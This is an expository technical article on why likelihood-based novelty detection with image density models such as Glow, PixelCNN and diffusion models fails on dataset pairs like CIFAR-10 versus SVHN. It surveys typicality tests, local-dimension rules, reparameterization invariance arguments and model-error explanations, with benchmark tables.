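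$$S_{\text{AD}} = -D - \sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{2i-1}{D}\Big[\ln\Phi(z_{(i)}) + \ln\big(1-\Phi(z_{(D+1-i)})\big)\Big].$$

It grows when the values have the wrong mean, spread or shape, so it would easily detect the point whose coordinates all equal 1. The other statistic measures patterns in how the values are arranged. It is the standard deviation of the power spectrum (the strength of each frequency) divided by the spectrum's mean. This ratio is about 1 for white noise and higher when the values contain repeating patterns.

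The method converts each statistic to its quantile among held-out familiar images and takes the larger of the two as the score. An image therefore counts as novel if either statistic is unusual. Calibrating the cut-off on familiar images controls the false alarm rate even if the flow is imperfect, but the method will miss more novel images if the flow is poor.

Bomatter and colleagues compared this score with single-image typicality and with Density of States Estimation (DoSE). DoSE extends typicality by checking how common each of three values is among the training images: the image's log-likelihood, its latent term and its volume term. All three detectors used the same continuous flows, and the results are AUROCs.

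| Familiar images | Novel images | Typicality | DoSE | Signal in the Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.421 | 0.432 | 0.671 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.954 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.910 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.986 |

The latent test also had the best average over the 19 types of corruption in CIFAR-10-C, at 0.85 against 0.78 for DoSE and 0.69 for typicality. Its worst result there was 0.60, on reduced contrast. Like most likelihood-based scores, the test still separates faces from CIFAR-10 photographs poorly.

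Some of the latent score's mistakes come from the flow. Large patches of constant background remain visible after the mapping, even in familiar CIFAR-10 photographs, and the Anderson–Darling statistic can then wrongly flag these photographs as novel. Bomatter and colleagues suspect that the network architecture is the cause. However, the latent score did not show the strong overall dependence on image complexity that they found in the likelihood, typicality and DoSE.

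### Likelihood combined with local dimension

Kamkari and colleagues try to estimate the volume directly. They use the local intrinsic dimension of an image, which is the number of independent directions in which one can move from the image and stay in the region where the model concentrates its probability. For data on a circle in the plane, the local intrinsic dimension is 1 at every point, because one can only move along the circle.

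Their illustration is a three-dimensional model with two components. The familiar component is a flat disc, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in two directions and a tiny $\varepsilon$ in the third. The novel component is a thin needle, with $\sigma$ in one direction, $\varepsilon$ in the other two, and a small share $\delta$ of the probability. The density at the needle's centre is about $\delta\sigma/\varepsilon$ times the density at the disc's centre. If $\delta$ is 0.001 and $\varepsilon$ is a millionth of $\sigma$, the needle's centre has about 1,000 times the density of the disc's, but only one sample in 1,000 comes from the needle.

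This leads to a rule with two thresholds:

- Flag the input if its likelihood is low.
- Flag it also if its likelihood is high but its local intrinsic dimension is low.
- Accept it if both are high.

For a flow, Kamkari and colleagues estimate the dimension from the matrix of derivatives of the map from latent space to images. They count the singular values above a small cut-off, because each corresponds to a direction in which the generated image can change appreciably. For a diffusion model, they add a little noise to the image many times and record the directions in which the model would move it back. These directions point out of the region of high probability, so they subtract the number of these directions from the total number of dimensions to get the region's dimension. They calibrate the cut-off for singular values on the training data.

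Adding the second threshold raised the AUROC for SVHN from 0.063 to 0.936 with a flow trained on CIFAR-10, and from 0.064 to 0.944 with a diffusion model. For MNIST digits under models trained on FashionMNIST, the two-threshold rule reached 0.951 with a flow and 0.912 with a diffusion model. CelebA against CIFAR-10 was again the hardest case, at 0.655 with the flow and 0.648 with the diffusion model.

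These scores are somewhat optimistic. A rule with two thresholds has many possible settings for each false alarm rate, and Kamkari and colleagues report the area under the curve for the best ones, whereas someone deploying the detector has to choose a setting without seeing the novel images. This scoring also guarantees that the rule never does worse than likelihood alone, because setting the second threshold to zero reduces it to Bishop's rule. For example, its score for CIFAR-10 under a flow trained on SVHN is 0.987, the same as plain likelihood's.

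Another experiment by Kamkari and colleagues bears more directly on whether high density can go with low probability. A flow trained on FashionMNIST gave its own generated images notably lower likelihoods than it gave MNIST digits. The flow's density is exactly right for images it generates, so the reversal does not depend on a mismatch between the flow and the familiar images. Kamkari and colleagues take this as evidence that poor fit alone does not explain the reversal.

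The dimension estimates also have problems. For diffusion models, they differ greatly from those of established estimators, although the detector uses only their ranking. For flows, computing the full matrix of derivatives is feasible with Glow but, according to Bomatter and colleagues, takes too much computation with modern continuous flows.

Guth and colleagues also found that the dimension around an image depends on the scale of measurement. Over a wide range of scales, different photographs had local dimensions from near zero to almost the full 4,096, and those with higher density had lower dimension. This agrees with Kamkari and colleagues' account, but it also means that their rule can mistake a simple, familiar photograph for a novel one, because such a photograph can have both high likelihood and low dimension.

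## Why density rankings depend on the choice of coordinates

A density is probability per unit of volume, and the volume of a region depends on the scale used to record the inputs. Suppose a waiting time $X$ follows an exponential distribution with rate 1, whose density is $e^{-x}$. Recording $\log X$ instead of $X$ preserves all the information, because each number determines the other. But the density of $\log X$ at $\log x$ is $x e^{-x}$, which ranks the inputs differently.

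| Waiting time | Density of $X$ | Density of $\log X$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.0099 |
| 3 | 0.050 | 0.149 |

On the original scale, 0.01 has about 20 times the density of 3, but on the log scale, 3 has about 15 times the density of 0.01. The logarithm spreads short times apart, making the interval from 0.01 to 0.02 as wide as the one from 1.5 to 3. The probability of each interval doesn't change, so the density of short times falls.

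When both laboratories use a lower-tail density threshold with a false alarm rate of 5%, the first flags times above 2.996, and the second flags times below 0.042 or above 4.77. Both know the true density, yet each flags only about one in six of the familiar inputs that the other flags.

### The invariance principle

In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2021) use this effect to argue that a density ranking alone cannot define anomalies, even if the density is exactly right. They treat an input as a record of some underlying thing, such as an object in front of a camera. Whether the thing is anomalous should not depend on the format of the record, as long as the format loses no information. But densities do depend on the format. By the change-of-variables formula behind flows, an invertible re-encoding $f$ divides the density at $x$ by $\left|\det\frac{\partial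 f}{\partial x}\right|$.

Le Lan and Dinh's first premise is that, with unlimited data and model capacity, a detector's decisions should be the same under any continuous invertible re-encoding of the input. They argue for this by analogy with classification. Researchers have trained image classifiers on JPEG data, on features from other networks and on encrypted images, without changing the labels. A perfect classifier for one encoding can be turned into a perfect classifier for any other by converting inputs to the first encoding before classifying them.

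Some re-encodings, such as linear maps, preserve the density ranking. Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues (2022) point out in *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* that this is because a linear map has the same determinant everywhere. The common practice of subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation therefore doesn't change the ranking.

Other ordinary choices of coordinates change the ranking a great deal. For the standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the density of the distance $r$ from the centre is proportional to $r^{3071}e^{-r^2/2}$, which peaks at about 55.4 instead of at the centre. A plain lower-tail threshold on that density rejects the centre, much as the typicality test does in the original coordinates. Whether the accepted region is a ball or a shell therefore depends partly on the coordinates.

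### Three constructions

Le Lan and Dinh prove three results about how much a re-encoding can change densities, assuming that the true density is positive throughout a convex region (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points).

A change of coordinates can make any distribution with a density uniform. Replace the first coordinate with its percentile, the second with its percentile given the first, and so on. The determinant of this map is the product of the conditional densities, which is $p(x)$ itself. The new density is $p(x)$ divided by this determinant, so it is 1 everywhere. For waiting times with density $e^{-x}$, the map is $1-e^{-x}$. A density threshold then cannot distinguish between inputs, and the typicality test accepts all of them because the entropy and every log-density are zero.

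The second result goes further: any continuous score $s(x)$ that stays above some positive number can become the density. The construction changes only the last coordinate, replacing it with

$$\int_0^{x_D} \frac{p(x_1,\dots,x_{D-1},t)}{s(x_1,\dots,x_{D-1},t)}\,dt.$$

The derivative of this integral with respect to $x_D$ is $p(x)/s(x)$, which is also the map's Jacobian determinant. Dividing $p(x)$ by this determinant gives $s(x)$.

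A change of coordinates can make a detector completely wrong. If a region of ordinary inputs holds 5% of the probability, we can choose coordinates in which the density is 0.1 inside the region and 1 everywhere else (with slight smoothing at the edge). A density threshold then flags the ordinary region and accepts all the true anomalies. The typicality test makes the same mistakes, because log-densities inside the region are about 2.19 nats from the average and those outside are only about 0.12 nats away.

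The third result concerns methods that map data to a known distribution, as flows do with a Gaussian. In two or more dimensions, a re-encoding can swap the densities of any two points and leave the overall distribution unchanged:

1. Make the distribution uniform, as in the first construction.
2. Stretch the space linearly until a ball centred midway between the two points contains both and fits inside the region.
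3. Rotate the ball by an angle that depends on the distance from its centre: a half-turn where the two points lie, shrinking to zero at the surface. The points change places, and the distribution stays uniform because the rotation preserves volume.
4. Undo the stretching and the first step.

The entropy is unchanged, so the two points also swap typicality scores. Many encodings map the data to the same standard Gaussian but place individual inputs differently, so knowing that the encoded data follow this distribution doesn't determine which inputs are anomalous.

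### White pixels that pass

In another example, Le Lan and Dinh drew 15,625 pixels from a mixture of three colours, each uniform over a small cube of red, green and blue values, and arranged them into one picture.

| Colour | Range of each value | Share of pixels | Volume of cube | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-black | 0 to 10 | 99.89% | 1,000 | 0.000999 |
| Dark grey | 10 to 11 | 0.01% | 1 | 0.0001 |
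| White | 255 to 256 | 0.10% | 1 | 0.000999 |

The roughly 16 white pixels have exactly the same density as the near-black ones, so neither a density threshold nor the typicality test can separate them, even though the white pixels look like the anomalies. Both methods flag the dark grey pixels, which are hard to tell from the near-black ones around them.

There is some reason to flag the grey, since it is ten times rarer than white. White stands out because it is far from all the other colours, and density does not measure that distance. The result also depends on how the colours are encoded. Squeezing the range from 0 to 10 into a width of 1 raises the near-black density to 0.999 and leaves the other two densities unchanged, so a threshold can then flag both white and grey.

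### Logarithms and colour models

Routine preprocessing can be enough to mislead a detector, even though, as Le Lan and Dinh concede, people rarely design input features to do so. Kasieczka and colleagues tested this on simulated particle collisions from the LHC Olympics, a public benchmark for anomaly detection. The features included the masses of the two main jets, which are sprays of particles. Physicists often take the logarithm of these masses because they cover a wide range, and this multiplies the density by the product of the two masses. Kasieczka and colleagues fitted one flow to the data with the raw masses and another to the data with their logarithms, then selected the 1% of events with the lowest density under each. The two selections shared only about 20% of their events.

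They conclude that no coordinates can be identified as best in advance and suggest trying several. Density scores are still used in particle physics. *Likelihood-Based Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in CMS Dijet Events* (2026) applies a flow to real collisions recorded by CMS, one of the detectors at the Large Hadron Collider.

Dauncey and colleagues calculated how the log-likelihood of photographs changes when colour is encoded as hue, saturation and value instead of red, green and blue. Over 20 CIFAR-10 test images, the switch lowered the log-likelihood by between 0.18 and 1.76 bits per dimension. These reductions depend only on the determinant, so they are the same for any model. The average gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN under Glow was 1.07 bits per dimension, so the switch could change which individual images a threshold flags. Dauncey and colleagues did not score the two datasets in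 the new encoding, so their results don't show whether detection would improve.

The switch multiplies a pixel's density by a determinant factor of $6VC$, where $V$ is the largest of the pixel's three colour values and $C$ is the difference between the largest and the smallest, with all values scaled from 0 to 1. Dark or nearly colourless pixels therefore lose the most density, and bright, saturated ones can gain some.

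Simple images also occupy very little volume in pixel coordinates. Dauncey and colleagues show that all of MNIST fits in a set of images with limited variation between neighbouring pixels, whose volume is below $10^{-116}$ when the volume of all possible images is 1. A model that assigned this set a probability of only $10^{-50}$ would still give it an average density above $10^{66}$.

Re-encoding also changes the entropy gap that helped explain the reversed rankings. It changes the entropies of continuous data but not the KL divergences, which depend only on density ratios, where the volume factors cancel. The lower entropy of house numbers is therefore partly a result of encoding the images as pixel values. Le Lan and Dinh suggest that dependence on encoding may be a simpler explanation of the 2018 failures, but it doesn't predict which image set will score higher in a given encoding. Variance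 and entropy explain that better.

### Discrete data

Discrete inputs have probabilities rather than densities. Relabeling them one-to-one doesn't change their probabilities, so there is no Jacobian determinant and the three constructions don't apply. PixelCNN assigns probabilities to discrete inputs and shows the same reversal, so continuous re-encoding can't be the full explanation.

Someone still has to decide which inputs count as the same. If the first laboratory rounds its waiting times to two decimals, 0.01 is about 20 times as probable as 3. If the second rounds the logarithms to two decimals, the logarithm of 3 is about 15 times as probable as the logarithm of 0.01. The ranking reverses as before, but now because the laboratories use different bins. A camera's designers make a similar choice when they decide how to convert light into 256 brightness levels.

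Li and colleagues give an example with categories, in which a model that records the frequency of each breed assigns any dog one hundredth the probability of any cat. This would happen if cats and dogs were equally common but the dogs were split evenly among 100 breeds and the cats were all of one breed. A model that recorded the frequency of each species would assign them equal probability.

For text, the choices Le Lan and Dinh list are tokenization (splitting text into units for a model), lemmatization (reducing words to their dictionary forms) and even the language. Lemmatization merges different texts and adds up their probabilities. A reversible tokenizer doesn't change the true probability of a whole text, but it changes the average per token because that depends on the number of tokens.

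### Whether a detector should be invariant

The principle has been the most disputed part of the argument. Shell Nº5's *Anomaly Detection and Invertible Reparameterizations* (2020), an early blog post on the paper, says the principle may be too strong and proposes requiring invariance only to a problem's known symmetries. For example, rotating a whole system of particles should not make it more anomalous. Abu Zaid's *The hidden assumptions and pitfalls of density based anomaly detection* (2022) reports that reviewers for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, rejected the paper mainly because they disagreed with the principle. The journal *Entropy* later published the paper.

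In an article for appliedAI, Abu Zaid sides with the reviewers and adds his own argument. Suppose the states of some particles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, except in one of $n$ equal intervals, where the density is half as high. Scientists want to find that interval, but they can only compare particles and record what fraction of the others have a lower state. These fractions are percentiles, so they are uniformly distributed wherever the interval lies, and the scientists can't locate it however much data they collect.

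An invariant detector must treat the original measurements the same way as the percentiles, so it can't find the interval even when the scientists measure the states directly. In one dimension, such a detector has to fix which percentiles it will call anomalous before it sees any data. Abu Zaid shows that for at least one position of the interval, at most $2/n$ of the region the detector flags (2% with 100 intervals) lies inside the interval.

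This is a strong objection to requiring invariance of a detector that learns only from familiar data. It doesn't justify the density threshold, though, because the threshold finds the interval only if the scientists chose the right scale. Le Lan and Dinh reach a compatible conclusion, that familiar data are not enough and a detector needs explicit prior knowledge. They prefer to supply it through a ratio of densities, which does not change under re-encoding. Abu Zaid would let the detector depend on the encoding and ask users to justify their choice.

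*Detecting and Learning the Unknown in Semantic Segmentation* (Chan, Uhlemeyer and colleagues, 2022) describes the two remedies, choosing an encoding and choosing a reference distribution for anomalies, as largely equivalent. The first construction shows why. Applying it to the novel inputs instead of the familiar ones gives coordinates in which the novel inputs are uniformly distributed. Bishop's assumption then holds, so thresholding the familiar density is optimal. Järve and colleagues conjectured that such coordinates always exist, and the construction produces them whenever its conditions on the novel density hold. But building them requires knowing the distribution of novel inputs.

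A fixed encoding can reflect some of this knowledge. *Dynamical uncertainty geometry for nonlinear transport* (2026) recommends stating which measure of volume a density refers to and transforming that measure when the coordinates change. It suggests measuring orbits by volume in the space of positions and momenta, which the equations of motion preserve. Amram, Letizia and Kuusela (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning*, similarly advise building physically motivated assumptions into searches for new particles. Pixel values have a weaker justification. Le Lan and Dinh note that they reflect camera tuning, image processing and arbitrary shrinking, none of which was chosen to make novel images uniformly distributed.

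Invariance to the choice of coordinates does not guarantee good detection either. Dauncey and colleagues built a detector from the gradients of the log-likelihood with respect to the model's parameters. Re-encoding the data adds a term to the log-likelihood that does not depend on those parameters, so the gradients stay the same. On single images of CIFAR-10 against SVHN, this detector had an AUROC of 0.875 with Glow, against 0.860 for typicality. With a diffusion model, its AUROC was only 0.557, against 0.901 for typicality.

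The argument also assumes positive density. If the density of the familiar data is zero at an input, it is zero in every encoding, so a perfect model would always reject that input. Le Lan and Dinh reply that adding slight Gaussian noise to photographs makes the density of photographs positive everywhere, and they doubt that photographs and house numbers are completely separate.

A positive density can still be extremely small. Suppose that an image of a house number differs from every photograph by at least 20 brightness levels at each pixel, and that the noise has a standard deviation of one level. The noise density at that image is then about 289 bits per dimension below its peak around a photograph. The colour conversion changed likelihoods by at most 1.76 bits per dimension. A contrived encoding could still reverse the ranking, but ordinary ones change likelihoods far too little to do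 so. If the two image sets are this far apart, the high likelihood of house numbers must come mainly from errors in the fitted model.

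## Whether errors in the fitted model cause the failure

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to errors in the fitted model rather than to Bishop's rule. They expect that the distribution behind CIFAR-10 would never produce a house number, and that the distribution behind FashionMNIST would never produce a digit. If so, the familiar and novel distributions have disjoint supports, and the true density of photographs is zero at every house number. With a perfect model, the lower-tail threshold would then have an AUROC of 1. The reversed rankings would come from fitted models that assign high density where the true density is zero. They concede that nobody can test whether the supports are disjoint.

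### If the supports overlap

Zhang and colleagues argue partly from what would follow if the supports overlapped. Some inputs could then have come from either source, so no detector could separate the two without error, which they find implausible for photographs and house numbers. But this unavoidable error can be negligible. The two bell curves in 3,072 dimensions overlap everywhere, yet a detector that measured distance from the centre would almost never misclassify an input.

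Because the familiar and novel inputs overlap, a wrong model can also detect novel inputs better than the true density can. The best possible score is the ratio of the familiar density to the novel one, so a model proportional to this ratio detects them better than a perfect model of the familiar data. With the two bell curves in one dimension, the true density has an AUROC of 0.295. A model that wrongly put its lowest density at zero and its highest far from it would reach 0.705, the maximum, because the novel inputs cluster around zero.

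Zhang and colleagues showed this effect on images whose true density they knew. They treated a published Glow network, trained on CIFAR-10, as the true distribution and generated 40,000 training images from it. They then trained a smaller Glow on these images for only 50 passes. The smaller network modeled fresh images from the same source less well, averaging 3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45 for the true density. Yet it separated those images from CelebA faces better, with an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96, because its errors lowered the likelihood of the faces more than that of the fresh images.

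This result is surprising, but it is a weak argument against overlap. Bishop's rule uses the density as a substitute for the ratio, so a more accurate density won't necessarily give a better detector.

### How small an error is enough

The disjoint-support account has to explain how models with good held-out likelihoods can assign such misleadingly high likelihoods to images of house numbers. Zhang and colleagues use a discrete example to show how this can happen. Suppose there are a million equally probable familiar outcomes and 10,000 novel outcomes that never occur. A model moves 1% of the probability from the familiar outcomes to the novel ones, spread evenly. Each novel outcome then has a probability of $10^{-6}$ and each familiar one $0.99 \times 10^{-6}$, so the rule ranks every novel outcome as more familiar than every familiar one. Yet the average log-likelihood of familiar data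 falls by only about 0.01 nats, from −13.82 to −13.83. With 100 novel outcomes, moving 0.01% of the probability produces the same ranking and lowers the average by only about 0.0001 nats.

For images, the necessary error is far smaller. Suppose a model $m_{\text{photo}}$ averages 3.464 bits per dimension on held-out photographs, as the CIFAR-10 Glow of Nalisnick and colleagues did, but correctly gives every house number a density of zero. Let $m_{\text{house}}$ be their SVHN Glow, which averaged 2.057 bits per dimension on house numbers. Now mix them:

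$$m(x) = (1-w)\,m_{\text{photo}}(x) + w\,m_{\text{house}}(x), \qquad w = 2^{-1000}$$

The log-density of a photograph falls by at most about $10^{-301}$ bits. A house number costs 1,000 bits more than under $m_{\text{house}}$, which spread over 3,072 dimensions gives an average of

$$2.057 + \frac{1000}{3072} \approx 2.383$$

bits per dimension. House numbers are now far more likely than photographs, by 1.08 bits per dimension. The actual CIFAR-10 network gave them 2.389, which corresponds to a weight of about $2^{-1020}$. The weight could shrink to about $2^{-4322}$ before the two averages became equal.

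Held-out likelihood can't reveal an error of this size, because telling the mixture from the flawless model by its fit to photographs would take something like $10^{301}$ photographs. Generating images from the mixture wouldn't reveal it either, since only about one in $10^{301}$ would be a house number. This fits the observation that image models never seem to produce the house numbers to which they assign such high likelihood. Training wouldn't correct the error either, because removing it would improve the objective by only $10^{-301}$ bits.

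The error matters only when the novel images have a shorter code than the familiar ones. If a model of house numbers included a model of photographs with the same tiny weight, photographs would get 3.79 bits per dimension and house numbers 2.057, and the rule would still work. The mixture therefore reproduces the asymmetry between the two image sets. Low entropy also matters in this account, because it determines how little stray probability is enough to reverse the ranking.

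Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, prove a related result about training images. Take any bounded density, a finite training set and a finite set of outliers. Another density exists that agrees with the first at every training image and is as high as one likes at every outlier. The proof has three steps:

1. Draw a small ball around each training image, and shrink the balls until together they hold at most half of the probability.
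2. Keep the density unchanged inside these balls.
3. Move all the remaining probability into tiny balls around the outliers. The smaller these balls are, the higher the density inside them.

The two densities have the same training likelihood, so maximizing that likelihood gives no reason to prefer either. But the constructed density would assign very low likelihood to held-out photographs, because it is zero almost everywhere outside the balls. The mixture is a stronger example because it does equally well on training and held-out photographs.

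### Whether the true density is really zero

According to Le Lan and Dinh, Zhang and colleagues blame the model because they assume that familiar data and anomalies have disjoint supports. Le Lan and Dinh reply that slight noise makes every density positive. They add that nobody knows in general whether anomalies lie outside the support of the familiar data, and that people often assume anomalies can occur within it.

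The mixture arithmetic strengthens this second point because it applies to the true distribution as well as to a model. Suppose the process that collected CIFAR-10 had a one-in-a-billion chance, for each image, of including a house number by mistake. The true distribution would then contain house numbers with a weight of about $2^{-30}$, which adds only 0.01 bits per dimension to their code length. If the entropy of photographs exceeds that of house numbers by more than this, even a perfect model would give house numbers the higher average likelihood.

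So "never" must be almost literally true. If we use Glow's code lengths in place of the unknown entropies, the chance of a house number must be below $2^{-4322}$, or about $10^{-1301}$, for the rule to rank the two averages correctly. It's hard to see how anyone could defend such a figure for a real collection process. This makes it doubtful that a perfect model would make the rule work, though it doesn't show that current models are right about house numbers.

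### What flows learn from images

The mixture was built to favour house numbers, but a real network is trained without any. Anyone who attributes the failure to model error therefore has to explain why the network wrongly assigns probability to house numbers and digits in particular. Kirichenko and colleagues looked for the explanation in the coupling layers of flows such as RealNVP and Glow.

In symbols, a coupling layer uses the unchanged part of the image, $x_{\text{id}}$, to update the rest:

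$$y_{\text{change}} = \big(x_{\text{change}} + t(x_{\text{id}})\big)\odot \exp\big(s(x_{\text{id}})\big)$$

A neural network computes the shift $t$ and the scale $s$. A large $s$ raises the likelihood by increasing the volume term. But it also magnifies the sum of $t$ and the pixels that the layer is changing, which lowers the latent density unless $-t$ closely matches those pixels. An image therefore gets a high likelihood whenever the network can predict some of its pixels from the others.

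In many layers, the changed and unchanged pixels alternate in a checkerboard pattern, so each pixel the layer predicts is next to unchanged pixels it can use. Nearby pixels usually have similar colours, in both digits and clothes. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a RealNVP trained on FashionMNIST easily predicted the missing pixels of MNIST digits. The scale was largest in backgrounds and other patches of a single colour, which helps explain why the volume term is so high for simple images. A constant-volume flow has no scale, but good predictions still leave small remainders, which have a high latent density.

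A flow can also predict pixels accurately without relying on their neighbours. In another experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues had each layer predict the whole top half of the image from the bottom half, or the reverse. The first layer of a three-layer flow predicted badly, as expected. The second and third layers reconstructed their halves almost perfectly, even for digits, although the network could not have learned from its training data what the other half of a digit looks like. This was possible because the first layer had encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, and the second layer decoded it. Kirichenko and colleagues call this co-adaptation and suspect that it also happens in ordinary flows.

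Flows do learn something about the subject of their training images. Kirichenko and colleagues mapped images into the latent space of a RealNVP trained on CelebA faces, replaced the latent values for a central square of 10 by 10 pixels with random ones, and mapped the result back to an image. The surroundings stayed almost unchanged, and a face appeared in the middle, even when the original image was a house number or a CIFAR-10 photograph. The facial structure the model has learned evidently contributes little to the likelihood of a whole image.

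### How much local detail contributes

Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021), in *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*, measured how much of the likelihood comes from local detail. They trained an ordinary PixelCNN and a restricted version that predicts each pixel only from earlier pixels at most three rows or columns away. The restricted version generates images that are consistent from one patch to the next but show no recognisable objects. The scores are in bits per dimension. KMNIST is a set of handwritten Japanese characters.

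| Trained on | Scored on | Full model | Local model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.12 | 3.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 3.33 | 3.35 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 2.78 | 2.89 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.50 | 1.49 |
| FashionMNIST | KMNIST | 2.48 | 2.44 |

Learning structure beyond each pixel's immediate neighbourhood let the full model encode photographs in 0.13 fewer bits per dimension, a saving of 4%, but made no difference to the code length for house numbers. House numbers still took 0.99 fewer bits per dimension than photographs, down from 1.12. The saving from long-range structure would have to be more than eight times as large for photographs to have the higher average likelihood.

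Widening the neighbourhood limit from one pixel to five shortened the code for clothing from 3.17 to 2.88 bits per dimension. The code for digits was shortest at two pixels, at 1.48 bits per dimension, and then lengthened to 1.51. Structure specific to clothing therefore does make digits less likely, but only by a few hundredths of a bit per dimension.

These measurements explain why models generalise to house numbers, but they don't settle whether that is an error. Smooth patches are easier to predict than textured ones, and a perfect model of photographs would predict them well too. It would differ from PixelCNN only if it also lowered the log-likelihood of house numbers by more than 3,000 bits per image because of their content, as disjoint supports would imply.

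### Changing the model

If the architecture causes the model to misplace probability on simple images, changing it should help. Kirichenko and colleagues tested two changes to RealNVP. One was a "cycle mask", which splits the image into quadrants and predicts each from the previous one, so that neighbouring pixels are mostly unavailable and information about the hidden pixels has to pass through several layers. With this mask, clothes had a higher average likelihood than digits, but CelebA faces were still slightly less likely than house numbers. A mask that only split the image into halves improved the rankings but left the averages in the wrong order for both pairs.

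The other change added a bottleneck of $l$ numbers to the network inside each coupling layer, so that the network could no longer copy its input. On FashionMNIST, a bottleneck of 100 numbers was enough to give clothes a higher likelihood than digits. Bottlenecks of 50 and 10 widened the gap by lowering the likelihood of digits while leaving that of clothes the same. On CelebA, the bottleneck also helped, but house numbers still had a slightly higher likelihood than faces. The results support the proposed mechanism, but they show a partial fix at best.

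Zhang and colleagues cite two similar findings. Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced Glow's convolutional layers, which process small neighbourhoods of pixels, with layers that connect all pixels. Maaløe and colleagues used a hierarchical variational autoencoder, which has several levels of hidden codes. When scoring an image, they replaced the inferred distributions of the lower-level codes with the model's default ones, so the score relied more on the higher levels. Both changes improved detection but lowered the likelihood of familiar images. Average likelihood, the usual measure of a density model's quality, therefore doesn't measure whatever error matters for detection.

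A more direct approach is to train a model to give particular outliers a low likelihood. Zhang and colleagues trained PixelCNN++ to raise the likelihood of FashionMNIST and lower that of MNIST. They repeated both kinds of training from five random starts.

| Training | Log-likelihood of clothing (nats) | AUROC against MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −1550 | 0.097 |
| Against MNIST | −1562 | 1.000 |

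The loss in log-likelihood was 12 nats per image, or about 0.02 bits per dimension. Kirichenko and colleagues obtained an equally clear separation with RealNVP on three pairs of image sets. These networks are therefore flexible enough to rank the sets correctly, but ordinary training doesn't produce that ranking. Zhang and colleagues suggest that one reason is that maximum likelihood favours models that spread probability too widely. A density of zero at a single familiar image makes the training loss infinite, whereas spreading probability too widely increases the loss only slightly.

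This fix doesn't transfer well to other outliers, though. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a flow to separate CIFAR-10 from CelebA, SVHN still had about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10. A flow trained to separate CIFAR-10 from SVHN had the same problem with CelebA. The small loss from this training also doesn't prove that the original likelihoods were wrong. If house numbers had a true probability of $2^{-1000}$, a model could still suppress them without measurable loss.

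### Averaging the errors away

Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow networks hardly helped, even though such networks make different mistakes that might cancel. The average is at least one fifth of the highest of the five likelihoods, so its logarithm is at most 2.3 bits below the highest log-likelihood, which is less than 0.001 bits per dimension over 3,072 dimensions. If even one network assigns too much density to an image of a house number, the average will too.

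Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, an expanded version of Choi and Jang's earlier paper, penalised disagreement instead. Their score adapts the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (WAIC), a statistical correction for overfitting:

$$\mathrm{WAIC}(x) = \mathbb{E}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)] - \mathrm{Var}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)]$$

The mean and variance are taken over five separately trained models $p_\theta$, and a low score marks an input as novel. Choi and colleagues used Glow for CIFAR-10 and variational autoencoders for FashionMNIST. The reported results are AUROCs.

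| Familiar images | Novel images | One model | WAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.075 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.756 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet32 | 0.938 | 0.956 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.423 | 0.766 |
| FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 0.920 | 0.987 |

Choi and colleagues were puzzled that WAIC worked. In a toy example with Gaussians fitted to samples, WAIC was highest at the centre, as the density was, so it should have accepted inputs there. They guessed that the likelihood of house-number images (SVHN) is very sensitive to a network's starting values and settings, which would support the view that errors in the fitted model cause the failure. They also found direct evidence of poor fit. A well-fitted Glow should map photographs to points about 55.4 from the origin, but the average distances for CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA were all between 42 and 54.

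Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce the result. With five of their own Glow networks, the WAIC scores of house numbers overlapped with those of photographs or were higher. They tested two known differences between the implementations, the optimisation algorithm and early stopping, and neither changed the result.

Two careful groups could get different results because the formula is sensitive to small differences in training. Under Glow, the log-likelihood of house numbers is about 2,290 nats per image higher than that of photographs. The variance penalty cancels this lead if the five networks' log-likelihoods for a house number have a standard deviation of 48 nats, assuming the networks agree on photographs. That is only 0.02 bits per dimension, so a slight difference in how consistently the networks train could take the AUROC from near 0 to near 1. The units also matter. In bits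 per dimension, the variance would be about 0.0005 and the lead 1.07, so the penalty would have almost no effect.

Ensembles are good at exposing errors that their members don't share. Choi and colleagues altered inputs to get an extremely high likelihood from their autoencoders. Plain likelihood had an AUROC of almost 0 on these inputs, and WAIC had an AUROC of 1. House numbers seem to be different, at least for Nalisnick and colleagues' five networks, which all gave nearly the same result. If that result is an error, it comes from something the networks share, such as their architecture or training objective, and adding more of them won't remove it.

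### What would separate the two explanations

Collecting more photographs can't settle whether the high likelihood of house numbers is an error, because house numbers have zero true probability under one explanation and could be too rare ever to appear in a sample under the other. Better held-out likelihoods can't settle it either, because they are insensitive to errors of this size. Both explanations are therefore compatible with the reversal persisting through years of better models.

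Artificial images with a known density are a better test of whether the failure requires model error. Kamkari and colleagues' flow gave images it had generated itself lower likelihoods than digits. Because the flow's density is the true density of those images, this shows that a reversal doesn't require any error. But a flow's density is positive everywhere, so the two distributions necessarily overlap in this experiment, whereas Zhang and colleagues deny that they overlap for real photographs.

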